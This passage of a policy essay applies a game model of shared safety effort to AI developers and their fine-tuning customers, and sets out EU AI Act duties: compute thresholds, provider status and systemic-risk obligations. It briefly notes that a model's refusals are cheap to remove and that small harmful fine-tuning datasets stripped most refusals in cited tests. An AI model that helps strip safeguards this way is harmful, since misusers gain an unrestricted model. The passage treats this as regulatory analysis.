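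In the invented example, the best standard for the two firms together gives 91% reliability. Meeting it would cost the customer about 2.4, for a benefit of 1.8. Participants in Varian's model can't leave, but a real customer in this position would probably abstain. With a tool that halved its costs, the customer could meet the same standard for 1.2 and stay. So the developer may need to provide such tools to keep its customers, even when the law requires customers to do the safety work.

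Varian also models an attacker who tries to make the system fail. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, it does just enough to make the attacker give up. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to make as much effort as it can, and the attack continues anyway. An open-weight developer probably has the higher ratio against deliberate misusers, since removing a model's refusals is cheap.

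### When does a customer become a provider under EU law?

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that develops it and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets those duties. Under their rough test, a language model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic calculations). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

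A customer that modifies such a model may become a provider if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The European Commission takes the use of more than one third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of a significant change. The Commission's *General FAQ*, as of April 2026, confirms this criterion and describes such cases as exceptional.

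Customers often don't know how much compute the original developer used. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that if they can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

The tutoring firm is far below both thresholds. Suppose it trains an 8-billion-parameter model three times on 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens each. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, this takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and the lower threshold is about 77,000 times as high.

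However, the amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor guide to how much safety is lost. Fine-tuning on the small harmful data sets that removed most refusals in Qi and colleagues' tests would also use far less compute than the threshold. The compute criterion is only an indicator, so the Commission could perhaps treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. Even so, nearly all customers can expect to have no duties as model providers.

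A customer that crosses the threshold has to document only its changes and the new training data, unless the model it modifies has systemic risk. In that case, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the customer must meet all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that both the customer and the original developer may need to comply.

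### What the original developer still has to do

The original developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give its customers information about the model's capabilities and limitations, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of free, open-source models can be exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. If a customer builds the model into a product for the EU market, the original developer's duties for the model still apply unless the developer has explicitly excluded that market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The customer is responsible for the product's compliance.

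None of these general duties sets a minimum level of safety, but the duty to inform customers could still help, as a tool does, by making lost safety cheaper to detect and repair. For example, the developer could tell the tutoring firm how much safety a typical fine-tuning job removes.

The Act requires much more for models with systemic risk, meaning the most advanced models, whose failures or misuse could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP belongs in this group. Developers of these models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the weights from theft. These duties apply from the start of the main pretraining run through customers' use of the model, so a developer can't meet them with a single round of safety work before release.

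The developer's own fine-tuning never creates a new model under the guidelines, however much compute it uses, as the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out. The guidelines treat any later development "performed by the provider or on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model's life. That wording could cover hosted fine-tuning, where the provider runs the job itself. A provider could argue that the customer is modifying the model, since the customer supplies the data and orders the job. Until the Commission or a court settles this, a provider that hosts fine-tuning of its own systemic-risk model has good reason to include customers' versions in its risk assessment.

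A developer also can't avoid systemic-risk duties by making its model safer, because the European Commission doesn't accept existing or planned safeguards as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk group. Those safeguards do count towards the measures the developer must take. A developer can build some safeguards once and apply them to several models, which lowers their cost per model.

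In the game, these rules are closer to a floor on the developer than to the weak customer-only floor that backfires. The match is loose even for systemic-risk models, because the Act requires effective and proportionate measures but doesn't set a safety score. For other models, the general-purpose rules set no floor for either firm. Customers may face separate safety requirements for the products they sell, but if those are weak, the developer could still be tempted to leave the safety work to its customers.

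Enforcement is recent. The Commission set 2 August 2026 as the date it would start enforcing all of these duties, including with fines, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. The guidelines don't cover liability, so other laws determine whether the tutoring firm or the developer would have to compensate a pupil harmed by the tutor's advice.
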